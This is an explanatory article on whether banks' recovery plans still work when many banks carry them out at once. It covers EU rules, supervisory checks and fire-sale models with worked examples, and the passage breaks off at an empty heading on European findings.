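# Do banks' recovery options still work when the whole system is under stress?

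## What is a bank recovery plan, and what options does it list?

A bank recovery plan sets out how a bank would repair its own finances after heavy losses or a drain of cash. The bank writes it in advance, its board approves it and its supervisor reviews it. The main part of the plan is a list of recovery options, such as issuing shares or selling a subsidiary, with an estimate of how much each would bring in and how long it would take.

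Supervisors began to demand these plans after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In *Recovery planning*, a Bank of England Quarterly Bulletin article, Sellar and Adeleye (2016) write that banks had not planned how to respond to severe stress, and so had trouble raising capital and cash when they needed them. Britain's financial regulator first required plans in 2011. *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires them in the EU. A bank must update its plan at least once a year and may not assume that the state will rescue it. Small banks can have simpler plans, but every bank that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, or that makes up a significant share of a country's financial system, must draw up its own. Banks under the ECB's direct supervision must submit their plans every year, according to its *Recovery plans* page. Large banks matter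 most here because their failure is the most likely to spread to other banks and to cost taxpayers money.

Each recovery plan covers one bank, but a recession or market panic hits many banks at once, and they may then try to use the same options at the same time. A plan that looks sound by itself could fail in those conditions.

### Recovery and resolution

During recovery, the bank's management stays in charge. The plan lists indicators, such as a capital ratio or the bank's share price, and sets a level for each at which management should consider acting. Under the directive, management may act before an indicator reaches its level, or decline to act afterwards, as long as it tells the supervisor without delay what it has decided. Sellar and Adeleye warn that a bank that fears the stigma of being "in recovery", or having to disclose its actions to the market, may set these levels so low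 that the plan starts too late to save it.

Resolution is the process by which a public authority deals with a bank that has failed or is about to. The authority is the Bank of England in Britain and the Single Resolution Board for the largest euro-area banks. *New EU rules on bank crisis management and deposit insurance (Part 1)* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, gives the three conditions in EU law: the bank is failing or likely to fail, there is no reasonable prospect that private measures would prevent the failure, and resolution is in the public interest. The authority can then transfer the business to a buyer, or make creditors absorb losses by writing down their claims or converting them into shares.

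Between recovery and resolution, supervisors have "early intervention" powers to order a bank to carry out its recovery plan or replace its managers. Amendments that apply from May 2028 let them use these powers sooner. Recovery can also make resolution harder. A bank might raise money by selling the subsidiary that provides key services to the rest of the group, and then buy those services from an outside firm. If the bank fails anyway and the outside firm stops providing the services, the resolution authority may struggle to keep payments running.

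### Capital, cash and an example bank

A bank can get into trouble by running short of capital or cash, and an option that fixes one shortage may not help with the other.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and ordinary lenders do. The highest-quality capital, which regulators call common equity tier 1 (CET1), consists mainly of common shares and profits kept in the business. Regulators compare CET1 with the bank's risk-weighted assets, the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. If mortgages carry a weight of 30% and company loans 100%, €100m of mortgages adds €30m to the total and €100m of company loans adds €100m.

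CET1 ratio = CET1 ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank with €50bn of risk-weighted assets and €5bn of CET1 has a CET1 ratio of 10%. If it loses €2bn on bad loans, its CET1 falls to €3bn and its ratio to 6%, assuming risk-weighted assets stay at €50bn (in practice the losses would change them somewhat). To get back to 10%, the bank could add €2bn of CET1, or shed €20bn of risk-weighted assets, two-fifths of its business on that measure, without losing money on them. Most realistic recoveries would mix the two.

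For cash, the usual measure is the liquidity coverage ratio:

Liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ net cash outflows expected over 30 days of stress

The easily sold assets are mostly cash, central bank deposits and government bonds. A bank with €12bn of them and expected outflows of €10bn has a ratio of 120%, above the standard minimum of 100%. A bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to pay depositors who all want their money in the same week. Capital, such as the example bank's €3bn of CET1, is a claim on everything the bank owns, and much of that is loans that will not be repaid for years.

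### What each option changes

Sellar and Adeleye sort recovery options into nine types: cost savings, dividend cuts, issues of shares or other capital, sales of businesses, sales of asset portfolios, exchanges of one kind of capital for another, changes to new lending and deposit prices, central bank borrowing, and market funding. The table shows some of the main types applied to the example bank, one at a time, with invented amounts.

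| Action | CET1 | Risk-weighted assets | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €3.0bn | €50bn | 6.0% |
| Issue €1bn of shares | €4.0bn | €50bn | 8.0% |
| Keep €0.25bn of profit that would have gone out as dividends | €3.25bn | €50bn | 6.5% |
| Sell a subsidiary with €10bn of risk-weighted assets, at a gain of €0.2bn | €3.2bn | €40bn | 8.0% |
| Sell loans with €10bn of risk-weighted assets, at book value | €3.0bn | €40bn | 7.5% |
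| Sell the same loans at a loss of €0.6bn | €2.4bn | €40bn | 6.0% |
| Sell the same loans at a loss of €1bn | €2.0bn | €40bn | 5.0% |
| Borrow €2bn from the central bank | €3.0bn | €50bn | 6.0% |

**Share issues** add the most capital per euro raised, and they also bring in cash. But they require investors willing to put money into a bank that has just announced large losses.

**Asset sales** always bring in cash, but they can hurt the capital ratio. Sellar and Adeleye make the point in general terms: a sale at a loss erodes the capital position if the loss more than offsets the drop in risk-weighted assets. The break-even point is easy to work out. If the bank sells assets with a risk-weighted value of X and loses L on them, its ratio becomes (3 − L) ÷ (50 − X), and this is higher than 6% only when L is less than 6% of X. For X of €10bn, the limit is €0.6bn. That may sound generous, but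 suppose the loans carry a weight of 50%. The bank is then selling €20bn of loans, and a discount of 3% on their book value is enough to wipe out the whole benefit to its capital ratio. Before its losses, when its ratio stood at 10%, the same bank could have accepted a discount of up to 5%. So the weaker a bank's capital, the smaller the discount it can afford. (All this assumes that the bank keeps the proceeds as cash or pays off debt with them. If it lends the money out again, the risk-weighted assets come back.)

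How an asset sale affects the liquidity coverage ratio depends on what the bank sells. Selling loans for cash raises the ratio, because cash counts as an easily sold asset and loans do not. Selling government bonds has little effect, because they already count.

The same arithmetic applies to **disposals of businesses**, and a healthy subsidiary may well sell for more than its book value. But a bank that survives by selling the business that earned much of its profit may not have a viable business left, and Sellar and Adeleye suggest that such an option might not be credible at all. Disposals also take preparation, because the bank has to work out how to separate the unit from the group's computer systems, staff and contracts.

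**Dividend and cost cuts** are small and slow by comparison, because they add to capital only as the bank earns or avoids spending the money. But the bank can largely carry them out by itself. Banks nearly always cut things like travel and training, which customers and investors hardly notice, before they sell anything important.

**New funding** means borrowing in money markets, issuing bonds or raising deposits. It brings in cash but does not change CET1. Money borrowed for a year improves the liquidity coverage ratio, but money due back within 30 days also adds to the outflows counted in that ratio. Securitisation, in which a bank packages loans and sells securities backed by them, raises funding and can also reduce risk-weighted assets if investors take on enough of the risk.

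**Central bank borrowing** lets a bank raise cash against assets that are hard to sell, by pledging them as collateral while keeping ownership. It also does not raise CET1. The directive has long required plans to analyse how and when the bank could apply for central bank facilities and which of its assets would qualify. Clifford Chance explain that stricter rules apply from 12 May 2028. A plan may still count on ordinary facilities, but may not assume emergency liquidity assistance or central bank loans on non-standard terms. Recovery measures should be private, so the change excludes one kind of public backstop (money or guarantees from the state or central bank).

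The options affect one another, so it would be a mistake to simply add them up. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that issues guidelines to banks and their supervisors, gives some simple examples in its *Guidelines on overall recovery capacity in recovery planning* (2023): a bank cannot securitise a loan portfolio that it has already sold, and cutting dividends may make it harder to sell new shares afterwards. A small bank may also have too few specialists to prepare several securitisations at once.

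### Scenarios and overall recovery capacity

A plan has to show how its options would work in three kinds of scenario that supervisors distinguish. In an idiosyncratic stress, an event such as a large fraud or a regulatory fine hits one bank while markets and other banks function normally. In a system-wide stress, an event such as a fall in house prices or a freeze in funding markets hits many institutions at once. A combined scenario has both, for example when a bank discovers a fraud during a recession.

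Under the EBA's guidelines, each scenario should be bad enough to bring the bank to "near-default" if it used none of its options. The guidelines call this the unmanaged case, and it should normally involve at least a breach of the bank's capital, leverage or liquidity requirements. A milder scenario would leave part of the list unused, so it would show little about how much the bank could do in a severe crisis. For the example bank, the fall to 6% is the unmanaged case. Whether 6% counts as near-default depends on the requirement its supervisor has set.

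Overall recovery capacity is how far the usable options would restore the bank's capital and liquidity across the plan's scenarios. The bank calculates it for each scenario and reports the range. Suppose the example bank has just two options, a €1bn share issue and the sale of a business with €10bn of risk-weighted assets. After a fraud, with markets calm, it sells the shares and gets book value for the business. It then has CET1 of €4bn against €40bn of risk-weighted assets, which takes its ratio from 6% back to 10%. In a system-wide stress, nobody buys the shares and the bank sells the business at a loss of €0.4bn. It then has €2.6bn against €40bn, or 6.5%. In this invented example, the same two options give a recovery capacity of 4 percentage points in one scenario and half a point in the other.

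### Two ways to lose an option

The share issue in that example could have failed for either of two reasons, and the possible remedies depend on which one it was.

One possibility is that the shock itself removes the option. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several options, or the same option at several banks. For example, Sellar and Adeleye note that a bank can more credibly assume it will still be able to issue debt after a large operational loss of its own than in a market-wide stress. If investors have stopped buying bank bonds altogether, a bank cannot sell its own even if no other bank is trying to. The same panic would probably close off securitisation and share issues too, so a long list of options can be less reassuring than it looks if they all depend on investors' confidence.

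The other possibility is crowding, where an option loses value because other firms use it at the same time. Suppose investors are prepared to put €5bn into bank shares over some months, and ten banks each plan to raise €1bn from them. Each plan is realistic on its own, but together they need twice the money available, so some banks will raise nothing, or all of them will have to accept much lower prices. Sellar and Adeleye describe how Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, can check for this by comparing the total that banks plan to issue with what they managed to raise in the financial crisis.

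One way to tell the two causes apart is to suppose that no other bank carries out its recovery plan. If the option still fails, the shock is the cause, and if it now works, the cause was crowding. Both will often be present, especially in asset sales, because a recession lowers the price of loans before any bank tries to sell them, and sales by many banks then lower it further.

A bank can make a reasonable attempt at estimating common-cause losses on its own by considering what a given scenario would do to its markets. Crowding is much harder to estimate because it depends on competitors' plans, which the bank's supervisor can read but the bank can't.

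## What do the rules require banks and supervisors to assume about other banks?

Before 2008, many of the banks that planned for a crisis planned for one that would hit only them. Some even expected to gain from a wider panic, because nervous customers would move their money to them from weaker banks (a "flight to quality"). Some banks do gain this way, but not all of them can.

*Directive 2014/59/EU* requires every recovery plan to include scenarios for system-wide events as well as for trouble at the bank itself. Under the EBA's 2014 scenario guidelines (EBA/GL/2014/06), these should be the events most relevant to the particular bank. A bank must therefore consider what a recession or a market panic would do to its options, but not necessarily what its rivals would be doing at the same time. EU law relies mainly on the supervisor to consider that.

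### What the supervisor has to check

Under Article 6(2)(b) of the directive, a supervisor must assess whether the bank could probably carry out its plan, and each option in it, quickly and effectively under financial stress, while avoiding significant harm to the financial system as far as possible. The assessment must include "scenarios which would lead other institutions to implement recovery plans within the same period". The supervisor therefore has to consider whether other banks' actions might make this bank's options less effective, and whether this bank's actions might harm the rest of the financial system, for example if its asset sales push down the prices at which other banks value their own holdings.

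The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1075* (2016) breaks this down into more specific checks. Three of them, in Article 19, concern simultaneous action. The supervisor must review:

- whether the bank's range of options is wide enough to reduce the risk that other banks' recovery actions will obstruct them or cause wider harm (Article 19(3));
- how far the options might conflict with those of banks that have similar weaknesses, for example because they are in the same line of business (Article 19(4));
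- how far the options would become less effective or less feasible if several banks used them at once (Article 19(5)).

If two mortgage lenders each plan to sell €10bn of home loans in a crisis, Article 19(4) should lead the supervisor to notice that they would be looking for the same buyers. Article 19(5) calls for the supervisor to consider how much less each would then get for its loans, and Article 19(3) whether either lender has something else to fall back on, such as a credit card business that the other lacks. These three provisions deal with crowding. Common-cause failure comes under Article 19(1), which covers whether the options would work in a severe macroeconomic or financial stress.

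The regulation has no formula for any of this, and no threshold at which a conflict becomes unacceptable. The EBA, which drafted the text, explained in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on the Assessment of Recovery Plans* (2014) that its mandate covered general criteria for supervisors to apply with professional judgement, not metrics or processes. Two supervisors could therefore disagree widely about how much crowding would weaken the same plan, and both comply. Article 19 also doesn't require supervisors to add the plans together or run a joint exercise, although it's hard to see how they could apply Article 19(5) well without doing something similar.

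A supervisor has six months to review a recovery plan. If it finds material deficiencies, the bank has two months to submit a revised version, with a possible extension of one month. The supervisor can then order specific changes to the plan and, if those would not be enough, changes to the bank itself, such as taking less risk, raising capital or changing its funding.

These powers are not well suited to crowding, however. When ten banks all count on the same investors, the problem might disappear if five of them chose something else, but nothing in Article 6 or Article 19 indicates which five should change. A supervisor could ask all ten to find alternatives. That would be fair, but it might remove a good option from banks that will later need it when they alone are in trouble.

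### What a bank can know about its rivals' plans

The supervisor must review the plan, but Article 6(1) requires the bank to demonstrate, to the supervisor's satisfaction, that the plan meets the criteria, including the one on simultaneous recovery. Formally, then, a bank must show that its plan would work while other banks carry out theirs, even though it has no access to those plans. The directive provides for sharing group plans with the relevant supervisors and resolution authorities, under confidentiality rules, but not with competitors.

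Respondents raised this objection as soon as the EBA consulted on its draft in the summer of 2013. The EBA received 14 responses. Several pointed out that firms could not take account of rivals' recovery plans they had never seen. Two wanted the authorities, particularly the EBA, to assess what would happen if banks took similar measures at the same time, and to give banks the results and recommendations. Another doubted that anyone could estimate such effects in advance, and one proposed judging plausibility only for idiosyncratic events. The responses also included a more basic complaint that individual banks' plans are the wrong tool for a systemic crisis, which calls for systemic responses.

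The EBA replied that plans could not be restricted to idiosyncratic stress because the directive requires them to cover system-wide events. It confirmed that supervisors are responsible for assessing conflicts between plans, but added that banks "should also be aware of these conflicts". It agreed that a supervisor should not automatically reject an option because other banks propose it too. This seems right, because a share issue that would fail in a general panic may work well after a fraud at one bank. However, the EBA responded to the request for a system-wide assessment by promising only to keep promoting consistent supervision and the sharing of experience among supervisors. It did not make anyone, including itself, responsible for telling banks how many others planned to use the same options.

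Without help, a bank can learn quite a lot about the type of action to expect from other banks, but very little about the amounts. A mortgage lender knows who the other mortgage lenders are. It can read their accounts, look up their past share issues and disposals, and reasonably guess that a rival with the same kind of loans would also try to sell them. It cannot find out how much the rival's plan depends on that sale, what level of losses would trigger it, or what the rival would do first. Listed banks must promptly disclose anything material to their share price, but that only helps once the crisis has begun.

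In 2013, one respondent suggested that supervisors could recommend extra options to a bank where they found gaps, without revealing how they had identified them. The EBA replied that a supervisor may well conclude that a plan has too few options, and that the directive already covers how supervisors should communicate with banks.

Supervisors do not have a complete view either. The ECB can read the plans of the large euro-area banks it supervises, but a big American or Swiss bank may want to sell shares to the same investors in the same month. The directive requires the supervisors of a cross-border EU group to consider how the group's recovery measures might affect financial stability in every member state where it operates, but it does not give any supervisor every plan that might draw on the same market.

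### A bank may not count on the state

Under Article 5(3), banks can't assume extraordinary public financial support in their recovery plans. This makes it much harder to plan for a system-wide stress, because the state may then be the only investor still willing to put money into banks. If private markets could not absorb what a bank wants to sell, its plan has to show a shortfall, which the bank can't fill with a government guarantee.

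The industry has also argued that banks should be allowed to count on a milder kind of official help. When a crisis begins, authorities often relax the countercyclical buffer, an extra capital requirement that they raise in good times so that they can lower it in bad ones. In 2023, two trade bodies asked the EBA to let banks measure their recovery against the lower requirement. The EBA refused because nobody can know in advance how requirements will change, and it preferred the cautious assumption that they will stay the same.

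Article 5 rules out plans that rely on state intervention, but it has no matching rule against assuming that other banks will stay out of the market. Either assumption can make an option look better than it is. A bank that expects to be the only seller in a recession plans on a higher price, much like a bank that expects the government to buy.

### How a bank calculates its recovery capacity

The EBA's 2023 guidelines on overall recovery capacity set out the detailed method for banks. Guidelines are weaker than the directive and the regulation because supervisors and banks must only make every effort to comply, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must give its reasons. The guidelines have applied since January 2024, when Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF (2024), adopted them with immediate effect. The calculation has four steps.

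1. For each scenario, the bank selects the options that would be available and appropriate, and leaves out any with a low probability of success.
2. It adjusts them for five "constraining factors", which are considered below.
3. It adds up the effects of the remaining options, over 18 months for capital and 6 months for liquidity.
4. It reports the range from the lowest to the highest result across the relevant scenarios, separately for capital and for liquidity.

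The period in the third step starts when an indicator breaches the level at which the bank would decide to act under its plan. If an option takes longer than the time allowed, the bank may count only the benefit that arrives in time. The EBA first proposed 12 months for capital, in line with most banks' existing practice, but extended it after respondents pointed out that selling a business can take longer. It left the liquidity period at six months because cash can drain away within days.

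The order of the options also matters, because each one changes the balance sheet for the next. For the example bank with €3bn of CET1 and €50bn of risk-weighted assets, issuing €1bn of shares adds 2 percentage points to its CET1 ratio. If the bank has already sold, at book value, a business with €10bn of risk-weighted assets, the same share issue adds 2.5 points.

The EBA's guidelines include an example of a hypothetical medium-sized bank with eight recovery options. The options raise its CET1 ratio by 4.5 percentage points in a system-wide scenario and by 3.6 points in a combined one, so its capital recovery capacity is 3.6 to 4.5 points. They raise its liquidity coverage ratio by 70 points in an idiosyncratic scenario but by only 40 in the combined one. These figures are all assumptions, and they don't show how much of the difference between scenarios comes from the shock itself and how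 much comes from other banks trying to use the same options.

### Do other banks enter the calculation?

Judging by the five constraining factors, the rules do not require a bank to assume anything about other banks. All five concern conflicts among the bank's own recovery options. The bank considers whether any of its options rule each other out, whether using one would affect another, whether its staff could carry out several at once, whether doing several together would damage its reputation, and whether doing so would damage its business model or profits.

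A careful bank could still consider its rivals at some points in this process. When it decides in the first step whether an option is "available" in a system-wide scenario, it could allow for other sellers in the market. The EBA also notes that disposals and fundraising depend on third parties, and lists this "market situation" among the possible impediments a bank should consider. But a bank could complete all four steps without considering its competitors at all.

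Paragraph 18 of the guidelines, which covers whether an option is credible and feasible, comes closer. One of its factors is the option's expected impact on the financial system. That is the bank's effect on others, so someone assessing a €1bn share issue could conclude that it is harmless to the system without considering whether nine similar issues would leave any investors for it.

Another factor is past experience with the option, at the bank itself or at its peers, where information is available, though often it isn't. A submission to the EBA, *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines on the overall recovery capacity* (2023), proposed removing peers from this factor because banks in trouble typically tell only their supervisors, for fear that publicity will make the trouble worse. The European Banking Federation's *EBF comments to the EBA consultation on draft guidelines* (2023)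 made a similar point, but accepted that recent sales of comparable businesses would be a fair guide. Even good information on peers could mislead, because a subsidiary that sold at a decent price when only one bank was in difficulty might fetch less with several others on sale.

Supervisors, who do have the plans, must review the bank's calculation. They may lengthen the expected timescales, remove options or cut the amounts, but the result cannot exceed the bank's own figure. They then grade the result as satisfactory, adequate with potential room for improvement, or weak. To help them, the guidelines provide for comparisons with similar banks, covering which options each bank lists, how much it expects from them, how long it thinks they will take and what obstacles it foresees.

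These comparisons help supervisors catch a bank that is out of line with the rest. If nine banks expect to raise €1bn each from a share issue and the tenth expects €3bn, the supervisor can ask the tenth to justify its figure. But if all ten expect €1bn and investors have only €5bn between them, every bank looks normal, and the supervisor has to add the plans up to find the problem. Peer comparison might also make crowding slightly worse. One of its stated purposes is to identify types of option that a bank has missed, and if supervisors push every bank to fill the gaps in its list, the lists will become more alike. This could still be worthwhile because a longer list gives each bank more to fall back on, but the benefit is smaller if the additions all depend on the same buyers.

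A supervisor could correct this under the guidelines, which let it reduce the amount it counts where a bank's assumptions are unrealistic, though they don't mention other banks' plans as a reason to do so. With €5bn of demand for €10bn of shares, it could count €0.5bn for each bank instead of €1bn. The example bank's share issue would then raise its CET1 ratio from 6% to 7%, rather than to the 8% in its own plan. This would be a straightforward way to put Article 19(5) into numbers.

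### What the industry objected to in 2023

The EBA received nine responses to its consultation on the guidelines, and much of the criticism concerned comparison between banks. The European Banking Federation argued that reductions by supervisors would be subjective and that comparing one bank with another was a poor basis for them. AFME (2023), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, agreed, giving the example that a bank with its own team of deal-makers could sell a subsidiary faster than a bank that had never sold one. In *GBIC comments on the EBA's consultation on its guidelines*, the German Banking Industry Committee criticised the draft for focusing solely on recovery capacity for peer comparison, and said the aim should be to identify the best recovery strategy for each bank. The EBA answered that it did not intend any mechanical reductions and that peer comparison was one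 tool among others.

The federation went further and argued that no one is better placed than banks to judge whether an option is feasible. This is probably true for much of the work. A bank knows better than its supervisor how long it would take to separate a subsidiary's computer systems from its own. But feasibility also depends on whether there are buyers. In a system-wide stress, that depends partly on how many other banks are selling, which the supervisor knows more about than the bank does.

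The severity of the scenarios caused as much argument. A scenario should normally be severe enough that the bank would breach its requirements if it took no action (section 1). Many respondents thought this too harsh and closer to resolution than recovery. The European Banking Federation wrote that large, diversified banks would have to assume economic conditions not seen in Europe since the last war, making any estimate of what their options would bring in highly hypothetical. The EBA kept the requirement, arguing that only a severe scenario tests all of a bank's options. In exceptional cases, it allowed a bank to argue that a milder capital scenario would still threaten its survival.

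The federation has a point about how uncertain the estimates would be. But its argument is also a good reason to take crowding seriously. If only a wartime collapse of the economy could bring a strong bank close to failure, then weaker banks would be in at least as much trouble, and most of them would be carrying out their recovery plans at the same time. (A sudden fraud or a run on one bank could be severe without affecting the others, so this does not apply to every scenario.)

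Both trade bodies preferred to measure the recovery capacity a bank would have in normal business conditions. AFME called this the only true measure of recovery capacity. It would be easier to compare across banks, and the EBA allows banks to use it as a reference when they work out how much to reduce their estimates under stress. It would be a poor main measure for a systemic crisis, because it leaves out the damage from both the shock and crowding. It's more useful as a starting point, because the gap between a bank's capacity in normal conditions and its capacity in a system-wide scenario shows how much capacity the bank expects to lose.

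The two bodies also wanted to narrow the factor on system-wide impact, so that banks would assess it through the continuity of critical functions, such as payments, that other people rely on. They saw the main danger as a bank selling an important business to a buyer who can't keep it running, and thought this very unlikely because supervisors have to approve the buyer. The EBA disagreed, and replied that an option might not be credible because of its effect on financial stability, which is separate from whether a particular service continues. The industry's argument works reasonably well for a single sale to a sound buyer, but it doesn't cover many banks selling at once. AFME did describe "numerous and massive disposals happening simultaneously" as a remote possibility, but it was discussing one bank selling several of its own subsidiaries. It considered this remote because a few options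 are often enough to get a bank out of even a very severe crisis.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the EU's tests on simultaneous action when it left the EU. The handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, contains a version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1075* with the same five points in Article 19 as the EU version. The only difference is that it refers to a British order of 2014 instead of the directive. A British supervisor therefore starts from the same three questions about other banks' recovery actions, with the same freedom over how to answer them.

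In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued recovery planning guidelines in 2016 that called for both market-wide and bank-specific stress scenarios. In 2024 the OCC extended the guidelines to banks with at least $100bn of assets. In 2025 it proposed to rescind them, so they may no longer be in force.

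## What happens to asset sales when many banks sell at once?

EU law requires supervisors to consider how much less a recovery option would bring in if several banks used it at once, but it doesn't specify how to estimate this. Economists have built models that try to do so for asset sales. They broadly agree on why prices would fall, but their estimates of the damage vary enormously. There are hardly any measurements for loans, which are the largest part of a typical bank's assets.

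### Why prices fall

A fire sale is a forced sale at a price below what the asset would fetch if the seller could wait. It isn't obvious why such a discount should last. If a portfolio of loans will probably pay back €100m in today's money, somebody ought to offer close to €100m for it, however desperate the seller is.

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the standard answer in 1992. The buyers who can get the most out of a specialised asset are usually in the same industry as the seller, and whatever hurt the seller has probably hurt them too. They can't raise the money to buy, so the asset goes to outsiders who know less about it and pay less. For a portfolio of small-business loans, the best buyer is probably a bank that already lends in the same region and can judge which borrowers will repay. But in a regional recession, that bank has bad loans of its own. A hedge fund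 may have the money, but it will want a discount because it can't judge the borrowers as well.

Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale, in work that began in the 1990s, emphasised how much cash buyers have. If buyers have €95bn between them and banks offer loans worth €100bn, the price can't be higher than 95 cents per euro of value. If banks offer €200bn, the limit falls to 47.5 cents. They called this cash-in-the-market pricing. Potential buyers could hold more cash in advance, but cash earns little in normal times, so holding it is only worthwhile if they occasionally get to buy assets cheaply. Some shortage of cash in a crisis is therefore to be expected.

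These two explanations have different implications for a bank that needs liquidity. If outsiders have plenty of money but want a discount, a bank that sells €10bn of loans at 5% below book value still receives €9.5bn, most of the amount in its plan. If the buyers have only €50bn between them, ten banks can raise only €5bn each on average, however many loans they offer. For a bank that needs capital, even the 5% discount can make the sale useless.

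### How large a discount can a bank afford?

As section 1 showed, the example bank, with a CET1 ratio of 6%, gains nothing from selling loans with a 50% risk weight if it has to accept a discount of 3%. The same reasoning gives a limit for any asset:

Break-even discount = risk weight × current CET1 ratio

For a bank with a capital ratio of 6%, the limit is 6% on company loans with a weight of 100% and 1.8% on mortgages with a weight of 30%. Any loss on government bonds with a weight of zero reduces the ratio, though a bank would normally sell those to raise cash, not to improve its capital position.

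When the whole system is under stress, a bank has to offer a larger discount to sell its assets because other banks are also in distress, while its own losses leave it less able to accept one.

### Ten banks selling the same loans

Suppose there are ten copies of the example bank, each with €3bn of CET1 and €50bn of risk-weighted assets. Each plans to sell €10bn of similar loans with a 50% risk weight, which would remove €5bn of risk-weighted assets. At book value, the sale would raise each bank's CET1 ratio from 6% to 6.67%. Now assume that every €1bn sold, by any of the banks, lowers the price by 0.05%, and that all ten sell at the final price.

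A bank that sells alone pushes the price down by 0.5% and loses €0.05bn. It ends up with €2.95bn of CET1 against €45bn of risk-weighted assets, a CET1 ratio of 6.56%, so the sale works nearly as well as planned. If all ten banks sell, they put €100bn of loans on the market and the price falls by 5%. Each bank loses €0.5bn and ends up with a ratio of 5.56%, which is lower than if none of them had sold.

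This counts only the losses on loans the banks sell. Suppose each bank keeps another €10bn of the same loans and values them at the market price. The fall in price then causes losses on €20bn of loans. A lone seller ends up at 6.44%, while ten sellers each end up at 4.44%.

| Banks selling | Fall in price | CET1 ratio, counting losses on sold loans only | CET1 ratio, with another €10bn at market value |
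|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.00% | 6.00% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 6.56% | 6.44% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 6.33% | 6.00% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 6.00% | 5.33% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.56% | 4.44% |

Without the extra loans, the benefit disappears when six banks sell, because the price has then fallen by the break-even discount of 3%. With the extra loans, it disappears when three sell, and smaller sales would not help. If three banks each sell €1bn instead of €10bn, the price falls by only 0.15%, but each bank still loses €0.03bn on its €20bn of loans and sheds only €0.5bn of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio is again exactly 6%.

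The entire price drop comes from banks selling at the same time, because the loans were worth their book value until the sales began. If a recession had already lowered the price by 2%, only one percentage point would remain before the 3% limit, and two sellers would use it up even without the extra loans.

The results depend on some strong assumptions:

- **Everyone sells at the final price.** If the banks got the average of the starting and final prices instead, ten sellers would end up at 6.11% without the extra loans and at 5.00% with them.
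- **The price falls in a straight line.** In practice, it might drop suddenly when buyers withdraw, or level off when bargain hunters arrive.
- **The loans that a bank keeps retain their original risk-weighted value.** If that value fell with the price, the 4.44% would become 4.47%, which is a trivial difference.
- **Each €1bn sold lowers the price by 0.05%.** This matters the most. At 0.01%, ten sellers would still come out ahead, at 6.44% without the extra loans and 6.22% with them.

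*Capital Regulation under Price Impacts and Dynamic Financial Contagion* (Feinstein, 2018) derives a similar limit for a bank that must always keep its capital ratio above a minimum while its own sales push the price down. Let z be the price fall that would result from selling the bank's entire holding if every sale had the same effect as the first. Selling can keep the ratio at the minimum as long as the risk weight times the minimum ratio is greater than z ÷ (1 + z). Below that limit, selling would reduce the ratio, and the bank could hold it at the minimum only by buying more of the asset and pushing its price up. Feinstein notes that banks don't do this in a crisis.

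With a minimum of 6%, the left-hand side of this test is 3% for the example bank's loans. The right-hand side is about 1% for one bank with €20bn of these loans, so the bank passes easily. If the ten banks acted as a single seller with €200bn, the right-hand side would be about 9%, and they would fail. A supervisor who applied Feinstein's test to each bank separately would find no problem with any of them.

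### Why would banks still sell?

Banks that value their loans at market prices have a reason to keep selling even as the price collapses. Suppose nine of the ten banks are selling, and the tenth values all €20bn of its loans at market prices. If the tenth bank doesn't sell, the 4.5% fall in price reduces its CET1 to €2.1bn and its ratio to 4.20%. If it sells too, its ratio is 4.44%. Selling is therefore the better choice for that bank, although it lowers the ratio of each of the other nine by about 0.22 percentage points. All ten make the same calculation and end up at 4.44%, when they could have stayed at 6% if none had sold. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better planning by any one bank wouldn't solve it.

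Feinstein points out that the first firm to sell gets a higher price than those that follow, so a bank that expects others to sell has a reason to sell early.

Braouezec and Wagalath (2019), in *Strategic fire-sales and price-mediated contagion in the banking system*, model this kind of decision for the American banks in the 2015 regulatory stress tests, assuming that banks affect one another only through prices. For the six with large trading businesses, they find that one failure could lead to significant further failures, depending on how strongly sales move the price. Braouezec and Kiani (2024), in *Preventing price-mediated contagion due to fire sales externalities*, compare banks that consider only their own solvency with banks that must also consider everyone else's. If bankruptcies can be avoided at all, banks that must consider everyone's solvency generally have a stable outcome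 in which fire sales don't spread failures, while banks that consider only their own may have no stable outcome. Banks with recovery plans are much closer to the latter, since they can't read each other's plans.

### A model of the whole banking system

Real banks own many kinds of assets in different proportions. In *Vulnerable banks*, Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015) built a five-step model of fire sales that can use banks' actual balance sheets.

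1. A shock reduces the value of some assets. Each bank's equity falls, so its leverage (debt divided by equity) rises.
2. Each bank sells assets and repays debt until its leverage is back where it started. A bank with €10bn of equity and €90bn of debt has leverage of 9. If it loses €1bn, its remaining €9bn of equity can support only €81bn of debt, so it has to sell €9bn of assets. In general, a bank sells its leverage times its loss.
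3. It sells some of everything, in proportion to what it owns. A bank with 70% of its assets in loans and 30% in mortgage securities sells them in that ratio.
4. The price of each asset falls in proportion to the total that all banks sell.
5. Every bank that owns those assets marks them down, including banks that the original shock didn't touch.

The sum of the losses in the fifth step, as a share of all banks' equity, is what Greenwood and colleagues call aggregate vulnerability. It leaves out the direct losses from the shock. Each bank's contribution is proportional to:

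assets × leverage × size of its shock × connectedness

Connectedness is high when a bank's assets are hard to sell and other banks own a lot of them. Because the four terms are multiplied together, a less indebted bank with the same assets as everybody else may do more damage to others than a highly indebted bank with unusual assets.

In this model, splitting a large bank into ten small ones with the same mix of assets and the same leverage changes neither the total amount sold nor the fall in prices. This complicates the case for letting small banks have simpler recovery plans. Each may be too small to matter alone, but if they all own the same kind of loans, together they could affect the market as much as one large bank.

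In the model, whether banks should own different assets from each other depends on which assets a shock hits. If it hits assets that are hard to sell, it helps for every bank to own a few of them, because each can sell other assets to make up its losses. If it hits assets that are easy to sell, it is better for different banks to own the two kinds, so that losses on the easy-to-sell assets don't force anyone to sell the hard-to-sell ones.

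#### What they found for European banks

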